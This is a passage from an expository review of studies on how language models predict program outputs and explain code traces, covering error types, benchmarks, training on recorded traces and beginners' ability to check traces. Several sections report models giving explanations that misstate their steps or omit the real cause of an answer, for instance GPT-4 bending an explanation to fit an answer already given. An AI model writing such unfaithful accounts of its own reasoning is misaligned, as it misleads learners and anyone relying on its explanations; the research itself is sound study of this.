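Abdollahi and colleagues found that, surprisingly, the programs models failed on were simpler on average than the ones they solved. The failure group had an average cyclomatic complexity of 2.78, compared with 4.10 for the solved programs. It also had lower Halstead difficulty, a measure based on the operations and values in the code, and scored as easier to maintain. Its programs were slightly longer on average, at 11.7 lines against 10.6, but that difference was not statistically significant.

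One possible explanation is that these measures describe the code but not the input. `count_groups` has a complexity of 3 whether the string has six characters or six hundred, but the longer string gives a model far more chances to miscount. A program with one loop and some large numbers can be simple in structure but hard to trace. This explanation would fit the large share of computation errors.

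The type of data may also matter. On CRUXEval's short functions, strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers from the model Rahmani studied. Rahmani then tested chains of functions in which each result feeds into the next. With five functions, the model got all 70 problems right for numbers, lists and other non-string data. For strings, its accuracy fell from 75% with two functions to 25% with five. Counting branches would reveal hardly any of this difficulty.

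The finding may also be partly an artefact. The paper does not explain how it classified a program that models traced correctly on some inputs and wrongly on others. The averages are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. The HumanEval+ programs have an average complexity of 3.1 and the LiveCodeBench programs about 5, or roughly 4.3 overall. The failed and solved programs both average less than that, which is odd if every program belongs to one of the two groups, though rounding may explain some of the gap. LiveCodeBench, the more complex collection, also had the higher failure rate.

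Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, found that accuracy fell steeply as complexity rose. In a test on 300 Python functions, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 correctly predicted 93.5% of outputs for low-complexity functions and 52.8% for high-complexity ones. A small Code Llama model's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 47.2%. But these are older models, and the prompt told them to give only the final value, so they had no chance to work through the steps. The complex functions also came from different collections than most of the simple ones and may have been harder for other reasons.

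The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different ranges of complexity. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues class a function as highly complex if its cyclomatic complexity is at least 7 or it has four or more levels of nesting. The averages of 2.78 and 4.10 are both well below 7. Complexity could matter little for simple programs but a lot for complicated ones, which would also fit the large drop that Liu and colleagues found on code from real projects.

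*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) and the October 2026 benchmark both found that complexity only weakly predicts a model's mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* tested how well conventional complexity measures separate the problems a model gets right from those it gets wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measures scored 0.63, while models trained to predict the same outcomes scored 0.86, so the failures have patterns that the conventional measures miss.

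*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* tested whether models made more errors on programs with higher cyclomatic complexity, separately for each combination of model, program collection and task. Of the 94 combinations with both right and wrong answers, 12 showed a statistically significant link before correction for multiple tests. Chance alone would produce about five. The tests looked only for more errors on more complex programs, so the results do not support the idea that models fail more often on simpler ones.

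There is weak evidence that models do worse on simpler code, but much better evidence that they still make mistakes on it. Many of the failures above involve counting letters or adding small numbers, so a learner can't assume that a trace is right because the program is short.

### How much the categories depend on the study

Labelling the mistakes involves judgement. When Gemini wrongly treated two neighbouring characters as equal, the researchers recorded an indexing error in one program and a control flow error in another. The full traces may justify the difference, but it shows how close some of the categories are. The researchers acknowledge that some subjectivity remains, and they don't report how often the labellers agreed before discussion. Computation errors would still dominate even if many of the mistakes were relabelled, because that category is more than five times as large as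 the next. The order of the smaller categories is much less certain.

The mix of errors also depends on the task. Hasanov and colleagues adapted the same taxonomy for a test in which models had to list the lines that run for a given input. Of the 483 errors they labelled across four models, 217 were "hallucinations", which in their study means marking a non-executable line as executed. Another 132 were empty or incomplete replies, while only 7 were computation errors and 4 were control flow errors. The two "hallucination" counts, 34 of 1,400 and 217 of 483, measure different things, so comparing them would be misleading.

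Both studies used only Python, and all the models whose errors they labelled date from 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes they still make may be of different kinds. The October 2026 benchmark covers newer models but does not sort their wrong answers by type, and its results cannot distinguish an arithmetic mistake from a misread input or a copying error.

Abdollahi and colleagues examined a trace only if its final answer was wrong, so the 1,400 traces also leave out any that invented a step and still reached the correct output.

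## Do the steps shown match the answer given?

The steps a chatbot shows don't always match its answer. It can give the right output after describing steps the program never took, and it can also trace a program correctly and then state the wrong output.

The following explanation of `count_groups("aabbbc")`, constructed for illustration, reaches the right output because two mistakes cancel out.

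> At i = 1, the function finds the first group, so count becomes 1. At i = 2, the letter changes to b, so count becomes 2. The remaining letters don't change count, so the function returns 2.

The function does return 2, but `count` is still 0 after `i = 1` and reaches 2 only when the letter changes to "c" at `i = 5`. A learner who ran the code would see 2 and conclude that the explanation was correct. They would then expect the function to return 1 for "aaaa", but it returns 0.

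### Right outputs with wrong explanations

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, examined how often models give a correct output with a flawed explanation. Nine models predicted the outputs of the 479 LiveCodeBench samples and explained their reasoning. Three experts labelled each explanation behind a correct output without knowing which model had written it. They accepted an explanation only if it correctly described the order of the steps and the changes in the data.

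| Model | Outputs right | Right outputs with a flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 16.1% |
| Granite Code | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| CodeGemma | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| Mistral | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% | 55.1% |

For Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, 0.2% is one program each. The other seven models are small enough to run on a single graphics card, and for some of them a correct output was little evidence of a correct explanation.

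One program checks whether a string is the acronym of a list of words. Given the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", it joins the first letters into "aa", compares that with "a" and returns `False`. Mistral correctly predicted `False`, but gave the false reason that "apple" does not begin with "a". When a program can return only `True` or `False`, faulty reasoning can easily lead to the right answer.

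The results for the two strongest models may be too favourable. LiveCodeBench came out in 2024, so its programs may have been in these models' training data. Most of the models, including these two, also got up to five attempts at each program and were told when an attempt was wrong. GPT-5.2 needed more than one attempt for 8.6% of its correct outputs.

### Asking about the middle of a run

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, instead asked models about particular moments in a program's run. Their benchmark has 60 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and 255 programs that solve them. Language models wrote the programs, and the researchers kept only those that passed the problem's tests, had enough branches and differed enough in wording from the other solutions. Each problem therefore has about four programs that do the same thing in different ways.

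The benchmark also has 243 questions about intermediate states. To create these questions, the researchers gave language models a program and its recorded trace and told them to choose the most error-prone step. The correct answers came from the trace, and human experts checked the questions.

The researchers gave the question-writing models one example in which a loop updates the list `[1, 5, 9]`. The loop doubles an item, adds the item before it and keeps the last digit. The question is what the program assigns to the second item on the second pass. The answer is 1, because 5 × 2 + 1 is 11 and the last digit of 11 is 1.

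Two of the benchmark's scores matter most here:

- **Strict output consistency** is 1 for a problem if the model predicts every output correctly, for every version of the program and every test input. Otherwise it is 0.
- **The process fidelity weight** is the share of the problem's state questions that the model answers correctly.

Suppose a problem has four programs and eight test inputs, so a model must predict 32 outputs. If it gets 31 right, it scores 0 for strict output consistency. If it also answers three of four state questions correctly, its process fidelity weight is 0.75.

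The researchers tested eight models and averaged these scores over the problems. In the direct condition, they asked the model only for the answer. In the step-by-step condition, they told it to execute the program one step at a time before answering. The table gives rounded percentages.

| Model | Strict outputs, direct | Strict outputs, step by step | State questions, direct | State questions, step by step |
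|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85 | 88 | 19 | 65 |
| o3 | 84 | 82 | 10 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66 | 68 | 62 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 65 | 68 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 42 | 52 | 28 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 34 | 63 | 63 |
| Claude 3.7 | 12 | 56 | 62 | 63 |
| Qwen-3 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 19 |

When GPT-5 answered directly, it scored 84.62 on strict output consistency but 18.96 on the state questions. Step-by-step prompting raised its state-question score to 64.93.

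Even on the problems where GPT-5 got every output right, it answered only about 19% of the state questions correctly when answering directly, and about 63% with step-by-step prompting. Gao and colleagues also report the average of the two scores multiplied together for each problem, which shows that the wrong states in these averages were not mostly on problems where the outputs were wrong too.

Gao and colleagues call this "superficial execution" and conclude that models often invent intermediate states behind correct outputs. The evidence for that is indirect because the state questions were separate from the output questions. The score shows that GPT-5 often gave a wrong value when asked for one, but it doesn't show that 81% of the steps in its explanations were false. The questions also target the hardest steps, and an explanation can be correct while covering those steps only briefly.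 This may be why the experts in the earlier study found almost nothing wrong with GPT-5.2's explanations, although the two studies also used different models and programs.

GPT-5's very low direct score is also not typical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both DeepSeek models answered 62% to 68% of the state questions correctly without step-by-step prompting, despite being worse at predicting outputs. Oddly, o3 predicted so many outputs correctly but only 10% of the intermediate values. The format of its answers, or how the researchers extracted them, may be partly responsible, but this is a guess.

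With step-by-step prompting, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68% on the states, though their strict output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. Some of the questions were unclear about which moment they referred to, which may have kept such different models at the same level. The scored set may also not be the one the paper describes, because the strict scores in its main results all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 91, not 60.

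The general finding doesn't depend on these details, since the newer GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted checkpoint states less accurately than outputs in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*.

### Does it matter who wrote the code?

CoRE includes several versions of each program, so it can also test whether a model's accuracy depends on coding style. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering directly, was right on about 90% of the individual programs but got every version right for only 66% of the problems. Gao and colleagues interpret this kind of gap as a lack of robustness. But a model that failed on a random 10% of the programs would get all of a problem's roughly four versions right about 63% of the time, so the gap alone is weak evidence that style matters.

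Models from five families typically did best on programs written by models from their own family, and second best on programs written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models scored 98.18% on code that OpenAI models had written. General difficulty cannot explain this pattern, because the easiest code was different for each family.

Familiar style is a plausible explanation, but so is the selection of problems. Each family's programs cover only the problems that family solved, and a model may find those problems easier to trace in any style. Some groups are also small, such as Qwen's, which has only 21 programs.

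The finding gives learners a reason to be wary of scores on model-written code, such as CoRE's and CRUXEval's. If familiarity with the code does help, these benchmarks will overstate how well chatbots trace student code. CoRE has no student programs, so it can't be used to measure by how much.

### Answers that come before their reasons

An older study, *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, shows one way that wrong steps get into an explanation. Researchers had GPT-3.5 write ten solutions to each of six beginner-level exercises, such as finding the longest word in a string. A tool then generated 399 multiple-choice questions about the 60 programs, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to answer each question and explain the answer.

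GPT-4 got 88% of the questions right overall. It named every function's parameters correctly, but scored 86% on how many times a loop runs and 70% on which values a variable takes. It didn't always do worse on harder exercises. On one of the simplest, which adds up the odd numbers among three integers, it got only 20% of the variable traces right, while GPT-3.5 got 80%.

GPT-4 almost always gave its answer before its explanation. In 14 of its 47 wrong answers, the explanation started correctly but then included a false statement that supported the answer. Ten of these cases were variable traces, three were loop counts and one was a question about where a loop ends.

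The program in the loop-end case calculates the average of the positive numbers in a list. These are the lines that matter:

| Line | What it does | Inside the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Starts a loop over the numbers | |
| 5 | Checks whether the number is positive | yes |
| 6 | Adds the number to a total | yes |
| 7 | Adds 1 to a count | yes |
| 8 | Checks whether the count is above zero | no |

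GPT-4 was asked which line is the last one inside the loop. It chose line 6, but the correct answer is line 7. Its explanation then correctly placed lines 5, 6 and 7 inside the loop, which should have led it to line 7. Instead, GPT-4 wrote in the next sentence that the loop ends on line 6. No step in the explanation supports that claim, which only repeats the answer it had already given.

GPT-3.5 made this kind of error only three times. More often, its explanation contradicted its answer. In eight cases it gave a wrong answer followed by a valid explanation, and in nine the explanation came first. GPT-4 had one such contradiction in total. Its replies were more consistent, but this made some of its mistakes harder to notice, because it had distorted the explanation to fit the answer.

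Based on a small informal test, the researchers suggest that asking for the explanation before the answer might reduce the problem. They also found the errors hard to classify. Two of them labelled the same 54 wrong answers and reached only moderate agreement before discussing their differences, so the figure of 14 is approximate.

### Do recent models still do this?

Recent models can still answer before explaining and get the answer wrong. In an example from Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, GPT-5.2 had to predict the output of a program that finds the largest product of any group of numbers in a list, in this case -4, -5 and -4. It answered 80, but the explanation that followed correctly gave the product of all three numbers as -80, so 80 could not be right. The correct output is 20, from -4 × -5, and GPT-5.2 gave it after being told that its first answer was wrong. The mismatch resembles GPT-3.5's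 open contradictions more than GPT-4's invented justifications.

No count like the 14 in 47 seems to exist for current models. The expert check covered only correct outputs, so it doesn't show how often a recent model invents reasons for a wrong one.

With reasoning mode, an answer on the first line is no longer a sign that the model skipped the work, but the visible explanation can still differ from what led to the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions accompanied by a sentence favoring a wrong option, such as an expert's endorsement. The sentence made the models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, three models mentioned the sentence in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%. The questions were not about code, but the results show that an explanation written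 afterwards can leave out the real cause of an answer.

Even steps written before the answer may have little effect on it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that, on easier questions, researchers could often predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS from the models' internal activity near the start of their reasoning, even though the models kept writing steps. On harder questions, the steps contributed more. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that the answer usually became fixed after one pivotal step, and that later hedging and rechecking hardly changed its probability. Tracing a long loop probably resembles the harder questions, since each value depends on the one before, but tracing a familiar short function might not.

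### Correct steps, wrong answer

A model can also write correct steps and then give the wrong answer, as in the traces from the previous section that went wrong only when the model reported the final output. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) found a clear case of this in logic puzzles that define an operation on true and false values and apply it several times in a row. With seven applications, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 puzzles wrong. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last one came to "true", but the model answered "false".

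The researchers then showed each of these explanations to a model in a new conversation and asked for the value in the last step. Claude Sonnet 4 read it correctly in all 31 cases, and GPT-4o in 30. A person could make the same correction by reading the last step. The puzzles are simpler than most programs, and the error nearly disappeared with eight or more applications, so the rate is weak evidence about code.

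In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the output a model gives for a program follows from the model's own trace. They had 12 open models, which either had no reasoning mode or had it switched off, write a trace and then the output for 788 CRUXEval functions. The share of outputs that matched what the trace implied ranged from 23% for a small Llama model to 74% for the largest Qwen model.

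The researchers also altered the traces, either replacing a wrong trace with the correct one or changing a value in a correct trace, and asked for the output again. The largest Qwen model's new output followed the altered trace in only 17% of cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that the more capable models often work out the output directly from the code and bypass the trace. A model may also ignore an altered value because it treats it as a mistake, which can be sensible. But a smaller Qwen model did no better when the researchers told it to give priority to the altered trace.

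These models are weaker than those behind the main chatbots, and reasoning mode might change the result. Still, the experiment shows that an output can appear alongside a trace without having come from it. When that happens, a correct output is not evidence that the trace is correct.

Before relying on an explanation, a learner has to check both its intermediate values and its final answer against what the program produces.

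## Why do language models make these mistakes?

A language model writing a trace has no separate, exact record of the program's values to consult. Controlled experiments show that models do much better when they write down intermediate values and when they have been trained on recorded traces. There is also evidence that names and familiar programs mislead models, but it is less consistent. The popular argument that small errors multiply at a fixed rate fits the data poorly.

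### What an interpreter has that a model lacks

An interpreter, the software that runs Python code, stores the exact value of every variable, tracks which line comes next and applies the same fixed rules every time. When `count_groups` reaches `count = count + 1`, the interpreter reads the stored number, adds 1 and stores the result, as reliably on the thousandth pass as on the first. Changing the function's name to `f` would not affect the result.

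A language model produces text in tokens, which are chunks of characters such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each token, it performs a roughly fixed amount of calculation on the text so far. A value such as `count` can therefore exist only in the text or in the temporary results of that calculation, called activations. The model updates the value using a learned pattern, which usually gives the right result but isn't guaranteed to.

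The model even has to predict which line comes next. Rahmani gives an example from Code World Model (CWM), the model Meta trained to write traces. The variables `a`, `b` and `c` held 6, 8 and 6. The next line of the program was `a, b, c = b, a, c`, which gives 8, 6 and 6. CWM instead wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b` and correctly worked out the result as 6, 6 and 8. The program had no loops or conditions, so the model only had to copy the next line.

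Tokens may also explain why models have so much trouble with strings. In another of Rahmani's examples, the separator "-." is a single token on its own, but the string "a-.-.b", which contains it twice, splits into five tokens, none of which is "-.". CWM failed to split the string at the separator. Similarly, "aabbbc" may reach a model as two or three tokens instead of six letters, which makes it harder for the model to follow a program that compares neighbouring letters.

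This explanation is plausible but unproven. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) also found that most of their models' errors on CRUXEval involved string positions or basic string operations. They too suspected that tokens were the cause, but suggested that CRUXEval's odd strings may also be unlike the models' training data. Neither study tested the explanation directly by changing only how a model splits text.

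Rahmani rewrote the programs that CWM got wrong, for example by replacing some string operations with loops over single characters. CWM's score on CRUXEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4%. The score could not have fallen, because CWM retried only the programs it had failed, so the increase is weak evidence that the way those programs were written caused the mistakes.

### Why written steps help

A model that answers at once has to work through every update in its activations before it writes the answer, while a model that writes out each step can reuse the values it has already written, so each new step needs only one small update.

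Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained copies of the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in different ways. A copy trained to give the output directly got 49.3% of CRUXEval's outputs right. A copy trained to write the variables after each line before giving the output got 78.7% right.

They also trained a version to jump between one and ten lines ahead, which forces the model to handle the skipped steps internally.

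| What the model predicted | One line ahead | One to ten lines ahead, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Which line the program reaches | 99.5% | 95.1% |
| What the variables hold | 97.7% | 66.8% |

The model could still predict where the program would be after several lines, but it got many more of the values wrong. This is good evidence that leaving steps unwritten causes some errors, at least in a small model.

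More text is not always better, though. The researchers tested a function based on the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. The function counts the repetitions. They tried nine starting numbers, and the results depended on what the model wrote down:

- Giving the answer directly worked for four numbers, the largest of which was 18.
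- Writing out every variable at every step also worked for only four.
- Writing only the variables that changed worked for five.
- Rewriting a single current state at each step, without keeping the history, worked for eight.

Nine inputs are too few for precise comparisons, but the results suggest that on long runs the trace itself can make the task harder, because the model has to find the right values among hundreds of old ones.

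### Do small errors multiply?

A common argument says that long traces must fail because small errors add up. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and it never repairs a mistake. The probability that all $n$ steps are right is then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step ($p = 0.99$) would produce a fully correct 100-step trace ($n = 100$) only about 37% of the time. The line-by-line trace of `count_groups("aabbbc")` has 15 steps, so the model would be more likely to get all of it right.

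| Accuracy per step | 15 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 86% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions may be wrong. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues report the accuracy of both single states and whole runs on CRUXEval, which allows a rough test of those assumptions. One of their models worked in bytecode, the smaller instructions that Python translates each line into.

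| What the model wrote | States right | Average steps | Formula predicts | Outputs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state, line by line | 96.3% | 8.3 | 73% | 73.3% |
| Current state, by bytecode instruction | 98.8% | 38.8 | 63% | 73.5% |
| Full history, line by line | 86.4% | 10.8 | 21% | 78.7% |

The formula's predictions are almost perfect in the first row, too pessimistic in the second and far off in the third. They are approximate because they use average lengths, but that could hardly explain a gap of almost 60 points.

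A more likely reason is that errors cluster. When a model writes a full trace, one early mistake can make every later state wrong. A few bad traces then contain most of the wrong states, while the rest are entirely correct. Because the steps are not independent, multiplying the average accuracy per state does not give the probability that a whole trace is correct.

Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team reports a similar pattern in *CWM* (2025). On CRUXEval, 96.9% of CWM's predicted states and 96.5% of its predicted lines exactly matched the real run. The figures for text length imply roughly 20 steps per trace. At that length, the formula would predict that at most about 50% of traces are fully correct. CWM got 88% of the outputs right.

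Accuracy per step also varies with the kind of step. In one run of a simple binary counter, a model from Armengol-Estapé and colleagues made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. Even at 99.99% accuracy per step, the chance of that would be about 25%. The same model failed on a smaller input to the same program, so length alone did not determine whether the model succeeded.

Errors can also build up faster than the formula predicts. In Rahmani's chains of string functions, CWM did well on each of the 15 functions when they were tested separately, with an average accuracy of 95.3%.

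| Functions in the chain | Formula predicts | CWM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% |

One possible reason is that each function passes on a longer and stranger string, so the later steps are harder than the single-function tests. The 95.3% may also be too high, because Rahmani chose the functions partly based on those same tests, which tried each function only ten times.

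The assumption that models never repair mistakes is harder to test. CWM got 94.3% of CRUXEval's outputs right when it reasoned freely and 87.7% when it wrote a strict trace, which doesn't let it go back and correct mistakes. Self-correction could explain the difference, but the free reasoning was also more than twice as long. An earlier version of CWM, before its final stage of training, did better with the strict trace (87.3% against 83.3%), so the training may matter more than the chance to correct mistakes.

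The October 2026 benchmark does not establish the formula either, because the researchers did not measure accuracy at each step. A longer trace of the same kind will probably contain more mistakes, but a learner can't work out the risk from the number of steps. A long run of simple, repeated updates may be safer than three operations on an awkward string.

### The pull of names and familiar programs

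A name such as `count_groups` has no effect on what the program does, but it can affect a model's prediction. Models learn from code in which names are usually accurate, so a name is normally a useful clue. It can mislead the model when the code does something else, as it does here.

The names in a program's code help language models describe its purpose. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the code for a Minesweeper game and asked for a summary. GPT-4o recognised the game. After the researchers replaced only the names, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper.

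Names also affect output prediction. *CodeCrash* tested 17 models from 2024 that answered without writing out intermediate steps. Replacing names with generic ones lowered accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, where function names are meaningful, but by only 2.4 points on CRUXEval, where every function is already called `f`. This difference suggests that the models had been using the meaning of the names, though the two sets of programs also differ in other ways.

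That result shows that good names help, but not that bad names mislead. Le and colleagues tested both, using four models and telling them to work step by step. They replaced the names in four ways, and in the misleading version a function that adds numbers might be called `compute_max`. These are the average scores for output prediction:

| Names in the code | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
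| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Generic, such as `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Hard to tell apart, such as rows of 1s and l's | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| From another field, such as medicine | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Misleading names lowered scores by only 3 to 4 points, and on LiveCodeBench they did less harm than any other replacement. They should have done the most harm if models simply followed names. Names that look alike did the most, perhaps because they make it harder to tell the variables apart. The samples were small, with 37 programs from ClassEval, a collection of longer Python classes, and 96 from LiveCodeBench. Le and colleagues also don't report whether the wrong answers were the ones the misleading names suggested.

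*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) provides better evidence that misleading names can push a model's output towards what the names imply. Changing the function's name harmed summaries more than changing the name of an input or another variable, even though function names appeared only about once per program. The tests covered summaries and code completion, but not traces.

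*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) examines whether misleading names make models confidently misread code, as they do with people. According to the paper, the resulting errors come from the meanings of individual names, and the models' handling of the program's structure is unaffected.

Familiar programs can also lead a model to repeat an answer that belongs to another input. Le and colleagues wrote new inputs for published programs and checked that the correct outputs had changed. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o still gave the old output 13 times, and Llama 4 Maverick did so 9 times. When the researchers also replaced the names in the programs with misleading ones, the counts fell to 2 for GPT-4o and 3 for Llama 4 Maverick.

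The old answers most likely came from the models' training data, and the familiar names probably helped trigger them. This could also explain why GPT-5.2 did much worse when Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs to CRUXEval's functions. However, the counts are small, and DeepSeek V3 never gave an old answer on LiveCodeBench.

Plain-language text inside the code can affect models more than names do. In *CodeCrash*, false comments about what the code did lowered accuracy by about 13 points. On LiveCodeBench, a plausible but wrong hint about the result lowered it by about 18 points. Models with a reasoning mode resisted most of these changes better, but they wrote two to three times as much text while resolving the contradictions.

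For `count_groups`, the name, the usual version of the exercise and the three visible groups all suggest 3, so a model that answers immediately could easily answer 3. A model that writes out each comparison has a much better chance of reaching 2. Misleading names had only a small effect in the step-by-step tests, which supports this. None of these studies tested this function or the newest models, so we can only guess how often a current chatbot would answer 3.

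### What training on recorded traces changes

Source code shows a model how programs are written, but usually not what values their variables take when the programs run. If this gap in the training data causes errors, training on records of these values should reduce the errors.

Llama 3.1 8B predicted a program's complete next state correctly only 10.6% of the time before Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained it on recorded program traces, and 96.3% of the time afterward. The traces came from more than 1.5 million runs of about 300,000 functions. Some of the improvement may come from learning the required answer format.

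Three studies compared models on CRUXEval's output prediction with and without trace data:

| Study | Model | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armengol-Estapé and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3% | 78.7% |
| *CWM* | 8-billion-parameter test model | 44.6% | 73.9% |
| *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5% | 75.5% |
| *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* | Qwen2.5-3B | 37.5% | 68.0% |

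The gains are similar, at 27 to 31 points, which makes a chance result unlikely. Part of the gain in the first row comes from writing any steps at all. The *CWM* comparison is especially useful because it covers otherwise similar models trained on different mixtures of data. All of these models are small, though, and started with low scores. It is unclear how much the main chatbots have trained on traces, or how much they would gain from more.

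Learning to predict what a program does also may not make a model much better at other programming work. In the same *CWM* comparison, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, barely changed (18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them). Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found no conclusive gains in writing code either.

Models can give incorrect explanations even when they have a recorded trace. In *NExT*, Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024) gave Google's PaLM 2 faulty programs with their recorded traces and asked it to explain and fix the faults. Only about 30% of its explanations were correct, and some mentioned error messages that did not appear in the trace.

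Ni and colleagues then had the model write many explanations and fixes. They kept those whose fixed program passed its tests, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. The share of programs that the model fixed rose by 26.1 percentage points on one set. The explanations improved too, although the tests checked only the code.

### How a recorded trace becomes an explanation

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* describes a way to turn recorded traces into the kind of prose that a learner might read:

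1. The researchers collected about 30 million Python functions, plus 35,000 solutions to contest problems, and generated inputs for the functions automatically.
2. They ran each program and recorded its variables line by line, leaving out very long traces.
3. They gave each program and its trace to another model, Qwen3-32B, which rewrote the trace as a plain explanation and stated the final output.
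4. They discarded every explanation whose stated output differed from the real one. About 80 million remained.
5. They trained new models to produce such explanations from only the code and the input.

The researchers call this process verification, but it checks only the final output, so an explanation with a false step can pass if its output is right. One of the paper's sample explanations contains such a step. The program finds the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list, and the input is a 1 followed by five zeros. The running total is 1 at every position. The explanation gives the correct totals but describes the total as "incrementally adding 1", which never happens. The paper doesn't report how common such errors are, but a model trained on these explanations could learn to write false steps as well as true ones.

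A second stage of training has the same weakness. The researchers had the models practise predicting outputs and rewarded them only for the right final answer. This improved the predictions a great deal, but it didn't directly reward correct steps. Qin and colleagues' method does, and it stops the reward at the first wrong step. On three tests, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 82.6%, compared with 79.2% for the best rival method, which rewarded only the answer. The methods differed in other ways too, so the step-by-step reward may not explain the whole gain.

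Training that rewards only final answers could help explain why chatbots sometimes give a correct output with a wrong explanation. This remains conjecture for the main commercial chatbots, because these studies did not examine how companies train them.

Training on traces also does not fully fix the most common type of error. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* identifies complex calculations, such as multiplying large numbers, as the main remaining limit. A model has to predict the digits that an interpreter would calculate exactly.

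## Why do beginners miss wrong traces, and what does it cost them?

To check a predicted trace by reading it, a learner has to work out what the program does, which is what they asked the chatbot to do. For example, the first wrong step in the constructed explanation of `count_groups("aabbbc")` is that `count` becomes 1 at `i = 1`. To reject this step, the learner has to find the two characters being compared, see that they match and conclude that the next line doesn't run. Someone who can do this reliably could have traced the program without help.

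Checking an explanation may be somewhat easier than tracing the program, because the explanation shows which values to look for and one false step is enough to reject it. But many beginners can't reliably trace short programs, and even experienced programmers often accept false statements about code.

### How well can beginners predict what code does?

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 Northeastern University students who had completed one introductory Python course. Each student did five tasks, for a total of 160. In each task, the student read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. The student then read a function that an AI model had written for the same problem and predicted what that code would actually return for those inputs.

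The model Code Llama wrote the functions, and half of the tasks used a faulty one. The researchers reminded the students that the code might contain bugs. One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, but a faulty version reversed each word again after sorting. Given "cat" and "dog", a correct function returns "god" and "tac", while the faulty one returns "dog" and "cat".

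| Result | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three intended outputs right | 95 | 59% |
| All three outputs of the code right | 52 | 32.5% |
| Intended outputs right, but at least one output of the code wrong | 55 | 34% |

Students passed the task only if they got all three outputs right, so their accuracy on single outputs could have been anywhere from 32.5% to 77.5%.

Understanding the problem helped students predict the code's outputs, but often wasn't enough. They predicted those outputs correctly 42% of the time when they had first predicted all the intended outputs correctly, and 18% of the time when they had not. They also did significantly better on correct code than on faulty code, partly because the study's design let them repeat their earlier answers for correct code without reading the function.

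The best models of late 2025 got about 99% of outputs right on short Python functions. The programs were different, but the gap is so large that when a beginner and a strong chatbot disagree about a short program, the beginner is probably wrong. Suppose the chatbot is right 98% of the time, the student is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When exactly one of them is right, it is the chatbot about 95% of the time. Deferring to the chatbot is therefore often reasonable, but it leaves the learner with no way to recognise the 5% of these cases in which the chatbot is wrong.

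### Unfamiliar syntax and the assumption that code works

Eighteen of the 32 students said the code was hard to read because it used Python features they did not know, and 13 mentioned unfamiliar library functions. One student had never seen "two colons used like that" in `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. Another saw a function that calls itself, a standard technique called recursion, but thought it was a mistake and predicted an error for every input.

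Zi and colleagues note that the model tended to write compact code, as experienced Python programmers do, whereas first courses usually teach longer, more general forms such as loops. This mismatch should cause less trouble when learners ask a chatbot about code they wrote themselves, but it remains a problem for code they copied from a website or had a chatbot write.

The students also seem to have often assumed that the code worked. Of the 32 students, 29 at least once gave the same output for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. Only three said they had made this assumption.

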